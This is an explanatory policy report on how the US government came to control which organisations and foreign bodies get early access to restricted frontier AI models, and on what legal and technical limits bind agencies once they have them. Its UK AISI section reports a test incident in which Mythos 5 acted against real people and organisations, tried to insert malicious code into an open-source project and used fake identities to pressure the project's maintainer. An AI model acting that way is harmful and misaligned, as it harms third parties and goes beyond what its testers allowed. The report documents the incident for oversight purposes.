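For those last four days, only organisations on a government list could use Mythos 5. An American organisation with only American staff had never needed a licence, but Anthropic had turned the model off for everybody and restored it only for organisations the government had approved. Anthropic probably proposed most of the names, since it knew its customers, but it is not public how the list was compiled or whether officials removed anyone from it.

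### The GPT-5.6 preview

The same week, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited one source for the request and called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day, 26 June.

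How much say the government had over the names is less clear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said the preview was for a small group "whose participation has been shared with the government". Read literally, this means only that OpenAI gave officials a list. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, about 20 in all. O'Brien (2026) gave the same account for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

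The most specific evidence is a report in The Information, quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". That would give the government a veto over each recipient. Altman was explaining a delay to staff, so he had some reason to stress the government's part in it, but two news organisations described the arrangement in similar terms, and OpenAI's own wording does not contradict them. The government probably did approve the participants, though it is not known whether it rejected any.

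OpenAI said that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, and Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. The restriction was brief. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad release. The White House disputed this description, saying that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Altman told CNBC that the process had been "very productive" and that there were things to improve for next time.

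### CNBC's report and the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

In mid-July CNBC reported that these were no longer isolated cases. Two people familiar with the matter told the broadcaster that the administration was now dictating which companies and other organisations could have the latest frontier models, which developers had previously decided through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a reprint of the story, includes a White House official's statement to CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases.

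This denial contradicts CNBC's sources less directly than it seems to, because the official was talking about whether a company may release a model, while the sources were talking about who may have it first. The White House could leave the release date to OpenAI and still insist on choosing the first 20 users. Still, two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry. The GPT-5.6 preview and the Commerce Department's June list fit the claim, but both restrictions had ended by the time of the report.

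The same week, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that section 2 of the executive order had called for. The order had given the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it, so it was about two weeks late. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws so that organisations do not get in each other's way, validates the flaws, decides which repairs are most urgent, and distributes patches.

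None of this gives GOLD EAGLE the power to admit anyone to a model. But its staff can hardly coordinate searches without learning who is searching, so the government will probably find out about many recipients even when the developer alone chose them. The clearinghouse also requires somebody to decide who is told first about a newly discovered flaw, and the order contains no criteria for that either.

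### What is known of the August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with invited companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Almost everything else the public knows about the framework's contents comes from anonymous people who heard about these meetings.

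Several sources told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The classified benchmarks may clarify these terms for cyber abilities, but a company that has not seen them cannot know whether its next model will be covered.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt, as three people separately confirmed to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption makes sense for admission, since nobody can choose who receives a file that is free to download. It also lets a developer stay outside the framework by publishing a model's weights, which would remove any control over who gets the model.

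Axios' sources said that only a limited number of government employees would have access to a model during the 30 days, that it would stay in high-security environments, and that detailed logs would record who used it. They said officials from several parts of the administration would review it, with no single agency in charge. At the meetings, staff reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out.

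The leaks reveal almost nothing about admission. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether they might include foreign governments. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers and the companies with access to it among the things the public did not know. Its text is now the subject of a lawsuit.

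The Cato Institute objects that this secrecy extends to the evaluators and their reasoning, so outsiders have to take the government's and the companies' word for the results. The objection applies equally to the selection of partners. If a regional bank asked for early access and got no answer, it could not find out whether there was a test for admission, whether it had failed one, or whether officials had forgotten its request.

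### Does this amount to licensing?

Several critics think the government now in effect licenses frontier models. The journalist Timothy B. Lee said so as early as 29 June, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). The longest statement of the case is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps add up to one because the president now determines what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to one person holding such power without rules or oversight.

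Rozenshtein takes a narrower position, describing the June directive as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts. If the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Rozenshtein argues, Congress should provide standards and a defined process. This position is compatible with licensing, as long as the licensing is done by law. Anthropic largely agrees, writing in its statement on the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

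The administration replies that participation is voluntary. Clause (c) of the executive order supports this, as does the White House's insistence that it did not approve GPT-5.6. Trump has also not invoked the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests. Biden's system was therefore formally more coercive, but his order was public and did not involve choosing companies' customers.

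Whether the critics are right depends on the period. A licensing system normally forbids an activity without permission, lets an authority refuse that permission, and punishes anyone who goes ahead without it. Anthropic was under such a system for its two best models from 12 to 30 June, and the word "licence" appeared in the letter. Conner calls this a stark contradiction of clause (c). That is fair as a comment on policy, but the disclaimer did not legally apply because Commerce relied on export controls, not section 3.

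The GPT-5.6 preview is harder to classify. Nobody has identified a law that obliged OpenAI to comply, so it was not licensing in the strict sense. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest products overnight, and OpenAI complied despite openly disagreeing. If a company waits for permission because it has just seen what can happen to a competitor, the lack of a formal requirement makes little practical difference, and "de facto licensing" is a reasonable name for the arrangement.

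There is less evidence for the period since August. VandeHei's report in December that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models suggests that the government still influences timing. However, Anthropic still approves organisations for its current Mythos model, and OpenAI still decides who gets Daybreak Red. The companies may clear these lists with officials first, as OpenAI did in June, but there is no public evidence that they do so routinely. Most likely, the White House can intervene in the choice of recipients when it wants to, but developers still make most of the decisions.

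### What would a developer risk by refusing?

No developer is known to have refused to take part in the August framework, so the consequences of refusing can only be inferred, mostly from Anthropic's experience.

The most obvious risk is another export-control letter. Such a letter needs no public notice and, by Kessler's account, no review by other agencies. It takes effect at once and can force a company to withdraw a product from all its customers. Mayer Brown warn that the department's reasoning could extend to any company whose cloud-based AI tools can find software flaws. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the June directive, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. The directive's legal weakness offers developers only limited comfort, because Anthropic has since released new models every two or three months, and a model could be out of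 date before a court ruled on the controls.

A developer could also lose government business. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two sides failed to agree on how the military could use its models. Jessica Tillipman, who specialises in procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives a huge amount of power to the agency negotiating the contract. Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute, and civilian agencies soon wanted its models. A smaller company with fewer customers might not recover so easily.

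Companies seem to have understood this before any of it was formal. In early May, sources at the leading developers were already cooperating with the White House, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the developers saw a need to do so to avoid "more draconian steps". After the August meetings, a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*). The blogger thezvi had made the point more bluntly when the order came out, wishing "good luck" to anyone who tells the president no.

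This argument has limits. The June directive was not a punishment for refusing to join the framework, which did not exist yet. According to Sacks, Anthropic had declined to fix a specific danger. A government might reasonably act on such a refusal whatever its relations with the company. A developer may also benefit from letting the NSA examine a model, since it may learn about weaknesses it had missed and would be in a much better position if something later went wrong. Some companies would probably take part without any threat, but while the threat exists it is impossible to tell which.

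### Could secret selection favour allies or competitors?

Conner raises two hypothetical cases. The administration could decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not, which might give one party better tools before an election. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but Conner argues that, without published rules or a published list, either could happen without anyone outside finding out.

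The evidence is mixed on whether the government was targeting Anthropic or responding to what the models could do. Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration when it received the June directive, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the decision. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans at that stage to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities. These facts suggested hostility to one company, but within two weeks OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, had to restrict GPT-5.6. thezvi took this as a sign that officials were reacting to capabilities and not simply trying to cripple Anthropic, though he still expected Anthropic to face more suspicion than its rivals and officials to use access as leverage for other things.

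Joint selection provides one safeguard, because a developer that helps to choose the partners would see the list and would notice a political committee or a donor's company among the power grid operators and hospitals. But a developer that depends on the government's goodwill has a strong reason to keep quiet, and confidentiality terms might require it to. It would also be less likely to notice organisations that had been left out.

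Established companies already have one advantage, even without any bad intent. Those at the August meetings know what the government expects of a covered model and can prepare for it, while their competitors have to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework's text published. Open models are exempt, so these developers lose little for now. A start-up building its first closed frontier model would lose more, because it would have to design its safeguards and release schedule around rules it had never read.

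Early access can give recipients an edge over their competitors. A bank that gets a covered model a month early can repair its systems before its rivals know what to look for, and a security firm can advertise that it found flaws nobody else could. This was also true when Anthropic alone chose the partners. Its early recipients included Amazon, a major investor in the company and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon also runs a large part of the world's cloud infrastructure, so it had a strong claim to early access on security grounds. But Anthropic did not publish its criteria in enough detail for outsiders to tell how much each of these facts influenced its choice.

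## What limits bind an agency once it has the model?

An agency with access to a restricted model may have promised the developer not to use it in certain ways. The model, or the service that delivers it, may refuse some requests and record others. The agency also has to obey the law. Different people enforce each limit, and whether they can depends largely on where the model runs.

### Contract terms, technical controls and public law

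A developer's contract terms can vary greatly from product to product. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Mythos Preview for defensive work only. Its usage policy for the Defense Department, now calling itself the Department of War, was much looser. As of January 2026, that policy permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". An NSA analyst whom the Glasswing terms barred from using Mythos Preview to break into a foreign network might therefore have been free to do so with Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers.

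Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The department's staff used Claude Gov through platforms run by other companies, and those companies agreed to the usage policy, so an official who broke it could have no direct contract with Anthropic. Anthropic could complain, go to court or refuse to supply the next model, but only if it found out about the breach. A person whom an agency wrongly watched would usually have no contract to sue under.

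Technical controls can stop a use before it happens. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a model keeps this training wherever it runs. Developers can also run separate software that checks incoming requests and blocks some of them. Whoever operates the service can verify users' identities, keep logs and close accounts. These controls sometimes interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

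Public law binds an agency regardless of what the developer has agreed to. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally require a court's approval before the government wiretaps someone in the United States. These laws restrict the government much less when it buys data that companies have already collected, such as phone locations. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the Pentagon's contract language, concludes that the laws on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the Defense Department can change many of the rules at any time.

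Rules on the federal use of AI have gaps too. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office directs agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards, but exempts national security systems. The government has not published the further requirements on early access that Executive Order 14409 calls for. Procurement law mostly concerns how an agency chooses and pays its suppliers, and does little to control what the agency does with a model.

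Judges, inspectors general and congressional committees enforce these laws, but they can't act on a use of the model until they learn about it. People rarely find out that an agency has secretly processed their data, so they rarely sue.

### How control changes with where the model runs

A developer has the most control when it runs the model on its own computers. It can log every request and answer, and it can cut off any user. Commercial Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. But logs may not show why an agency made a request. For example, a request to find flaws in a mail server may not reveal whose server it is, and that information may exist only in the agency's own files.

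If an agency uses the model through a cloud provider, the provider runs the machines, manages the account and keeps its own usage records. How much the developer sees depends on its agreement with the provider. The developer can still withdraw the model from everybody, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it may need the provider's help to act against a single customer. The arrangement helps accountability because an inspector or a court could ask the provider for records that neither the agency nor the developer controls.

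On a classified network, the developer loses nearly all of this control. The best public description is in Judge Lin's order, which addressed the government's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Judge Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

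An installed model also stays as it is until someone replaces it. The department and its cloud providers test each new version, and the department decides when to install it. Anthropic's remaining influence lies in how it trains the next version and whether it supplies one.

All this evidence concerns Claude Gov, which was not a withheld model. It probably applies to Mythos on a classified network too, because the same isolation would keep Anthropic from seeing the traffic. Anthropic has reportedly placed engineers at the NSA who might see more, but what they are allowed to tell the company is not public.

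| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop | Who else has records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own computers | Requests and answers, but not always their purpose | Single requests, single accounts or the whole service | The agency |
| Cloud provider | Depends on its agreement with the provider | The whole service; single customers perhaps only with the provider's help | The provider and the agency |
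| Classified network | Almost nothing | Only the supply of future versions, apart from refusals it has trained into the model | The agency and its contractors |

A developer may know little about how an agency uses its model. During the war in Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. At the time, the US military's Maven targeting system, made by Palantir, reportedly ran Claude. This was not one of Anthropic's withheld models. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

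The court record makes it believable that Amodei did not know what Claude had done, since Anthropic could not see the prompts and would have had to ask the Pentagon or a contractor. He may also have had legal or commercial reasons to say little. His answer is not evidence that Claude contributed to the strike.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for more than a year the relationship went well. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. A dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. According to Judge Lin's order, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for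 all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, that Claude was not safe for either use. Anthropic believed Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

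Michael objected that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander under attack could hardly wait for Anthropic to grant one. But the purpose of the call would have been to relax a ban, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

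Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection. Michael still wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model can find out only by asking, and here the government treated such an inquiry as evidence of a threat.

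On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

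The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies soon stopped using Claude.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted use for any lawful purpose but negotiated the right to install technical guardrails. Its contract first protected only Americans' "private information", which would have left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Axios reported that a few days later the two sides extended the protection to commercially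 acquired data. OpenAI's national security lead said the company had intended "all lawful use" to mean the law as it stood at signing, which would stop the Pentagon from widening its permission later. Astral Codex Ten judged OpenAI's protections insufficient.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo that Michael had dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

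### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation under this law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

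Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that openly insisting on a contract term was not sabotage, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government's account had also changed. In mid-March Michael had declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he described only the risk from future updates. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

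In her ruling, Judge Lin also questioned why the government would discuss working with Anthropic on Mythos if it really thought the company was a saboteur. She cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model, and an Anthropic executive's declaration that the company had extended access to "government partners". The declaration is rare on-the-record evidence that government bodies received Mythos, although the order's account of the declaration does not name them.

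The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear a challenge under it. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two early rulings left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts, though defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, MeriTalk reported.

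The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. It held that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch, but the majority pointed out that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use old versions for ever. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

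Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at subversion by deceptive means and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to on the meaning of "supply chain risk". The 2018 law, unlike the narrower statute Judge Lin interpreted, lacks the word "adversary", and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with that interpretation. The rulings do conflict on the government's motive. The majority reasonably notes that the demand for a lawful-use clause came before the public quarrel, and Anthropic's refusal clearly prompted the designation. But Judge Lin's account is more convincing on the wider set of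 punishments, because a refusal to sign a contract does not explain why Hegseth barred military contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that order.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among the request's supporters, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the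 executive in three major cases since 2018.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) highlights Judge Henderson's warning that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable counts as a certain manipulator. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but the warning seems sound. A restriction does little to restrain an agency unless the developer can enforce it, and for now the ruling means that an enforceable restriction may get the developer excluded.

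### The reported terms of the NSA contract

During this litigation, Anthropic was reportedly negotiating a separate contract with the NSA. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* and The Next Web both relay the account from the New York Times. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. Intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on classified networks, but Mythos could run on older chips.

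The contract reportedly bars the use of the model to process Americans' data and omits the "any lawful use" language. If so, part of the Defense Department agreed to much of what the department had blacklisted Anthropic for requesting. The chip shortage probably helped Anthropic by leaving the NSA with few alternatives. That advantage may not last, because the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy more chips for the spy agencies.

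Both outlets summarised the same newspaper report, so they do not confirm each other. The parties were still finalising the contract when the report appeared, and it is not publicly known whether they signed it. DiMolfetta's later mention of NSA "carveouts" with Anthropic suggests some special arrangement took effect. The government has not publicly explained how such a contract fits with the department's early-March order to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

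The clause as reported sounds stricter than a ban on mass surveillance, since it would cover even one American's emails. Taken literally, it would be very hard to follow, because foreigners whom the NSA watches sometimes write to Americans, and the military networks that its red teams test contain a lot of Americans' data. The contract presumably has definitions or exceptions for such cases, and the strength of the protection depends on them, but its text is not public. Anthropic would also struggle to detect a breach on a classified network, so in practice it would be relying on the NSA to police itself.

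### Should a company be able to limit a lawful use?

The administration argues that elected officials, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. After the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company may change its terms when its owners or interests change. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and if they all adopted the same ban, they would in effect set military policy without a vote. Amodei himself wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

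But the argument does not justify everything the department did. A government that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another, and nobody in the California case disputed the department's right to do so. Anthropic never tried to stop it from using a competitor's model for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The argument is stronger when the government has only one suitable model, as the NSA reportedly did on its older chips. That is a reason for Congress to decide what suppliers must provide, but it does not justify calling the supplier a threat.

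"Lawful" is also a weaker standard than it sounds when the agency using the model can rewrite some of the rules and keep its interpretation of others secret. This is the best reason to put limits in a contract. A developer and an agency can agree to a one-sentence ban long before Congress or the courts work out how surveillance law applies to AI. If the agency breaks the ban, the developer has grounds to object and withhold the next model.

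Some defenders of contract terms go further and call them, mostly wrongly, the only limit that an outsider can check. Anyone can read a statute, but the public learned the details of Anthropic's two bans largely because the parties had a dispute over them, and knows about the NSA clause only from a press report. Even an outsider who had the full text of a contract would learn only what the agency had promised.

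Contract terms are most effective when the developer runs the model, because it can check its own logs to see whether the agency is complying. On a classified network, that check would require someone with a security clearance, access to the agency's logs and no stake in its operations. An inspector general could do it, but there is no public evidence that one has done so for Mythos.

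## How do foreign governments get access?

Britain gets access to restricted American models by agreement with their developers, who let a government institute test them. Organisations in other allied countries have joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and the European Union has the legal power to examine models sold there. The US government can disrupt all of these arrangements. In 2026 it twice kept new models from foreign recipients, first through an order in June and then through a request that became public in September.

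### What the UK AI Security Institute received and published

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot compel a developer to provide a model, but the British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere. The institute says each memorandum includes a commitment to work with it. As a trusted testing partner, UK AISI can also switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests resembling an attack, so it sees more of what a model can do than an ordinary customer does.

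The AI Security Institute published its first results on Mythos Preview in April. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

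In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts. This version also finished a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten attempts, which the April version had never managed. A government that had tested only the April version would have underestimated the model within weeks.

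The simulated networks had no defenders, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. Outsiders could still compare Anthropic's claims with a government body's own measurements. In the United States, CAISI has published fewer such measurements since June, when officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

UK AISI also disclosed its own worst failure. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, including Mythos 5. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and deliberately left the internet connection open. In ten runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The most serious action, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Mythos 5 created fake identities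 to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. The institute found no real-world harm and planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

This account comes from the organisation that made the mistake, but it is detailed and unflattering. The organisation warned other testers that a common way of running these exercises had become dangerous. If the same thing had happened at an undisclosed recipient, those testers and the public might not have found out.

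### The American request to wait

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get the model. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), the decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

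Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. "Because they're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

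That last claim is hard to check. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release in early September. This would fit the policy only if US officials had already finished with Astra. The policy may also have been newer or less uniform than the official suggested.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays the report, which says American developers can again share models with the institute before release without going against the administration. Britain still has no right to the models, so UK AISI depends on each developer's willingness to share and on the administration not changing its mind again.

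### Do British intelligence agencies use Mythos?

UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The two have published advice on how defenders can use frontier AI, and the NCSC has published its own guidance on using AI models to find flaws. An agency can write such guidance from UK AISI's results without using a restricted model itself.

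In June, a summary on the newsletter site Latent Space cited unnamed sources who said Anthropic planned to give Mythos to "Five Eyes" and NATO. Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the remark could well refer to GCHQ. But it describes only a plan, does not identify any agency, and could equally mean civilian cyber defence bodies. This does not establish that British intelligence agencies use the model, either through UK AISI or under a separate arrangement. UK AISI's own access does not imply that they do either, because the institute received the models for testing.

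### Project Glasswing's partners abroad

On 2 June Anthropic announced that the roughly 150 organisations joining Glasswing were based in more than 15 countries. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Many supply power, water, healthcare or communications, and others maintain software that governments rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It said it had consulted the US government for several weeks beforehand and intended to add more organisations overseas.

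Anthropic did not name the countries. The Financial Times listed 14 of them, citing one unnamed person. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list from TechCrunch. All 14 are friendly to the United States. Seven are EU members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland.

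The list gives the countries where recipients are based, but the governments of those countries may not have access. For example, a Japanese telephone company could scan its network with Mythos while Japan's ministries had no access. The ministries would benefit from a safer network, but they would learn about flaws in their own systems only if somebody else found them.

Jones reports that Mythos prompted crisis meetings of finance ministers and central bankers, and that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it serious enough to warrant every finance minister's attention. Some governments can learn from Britain without having the model. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperation in AI safety and security.

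### What the June directive did to foreign users

The June export-control directive covered both a hospital in Lyon and a French engineer at a bank in New York. Neither had access while Anthropic had the models turned off for everyone. On 26 June, Washington cleared what South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) called "trusted" US firms, so the engineer could use Mythos 5 if the bank was on the list. The hospital had to wait until the controls ended on 30 June. The directive did not cover Mythos Preview, so foreign partners could presumably keep using that older model throughout.

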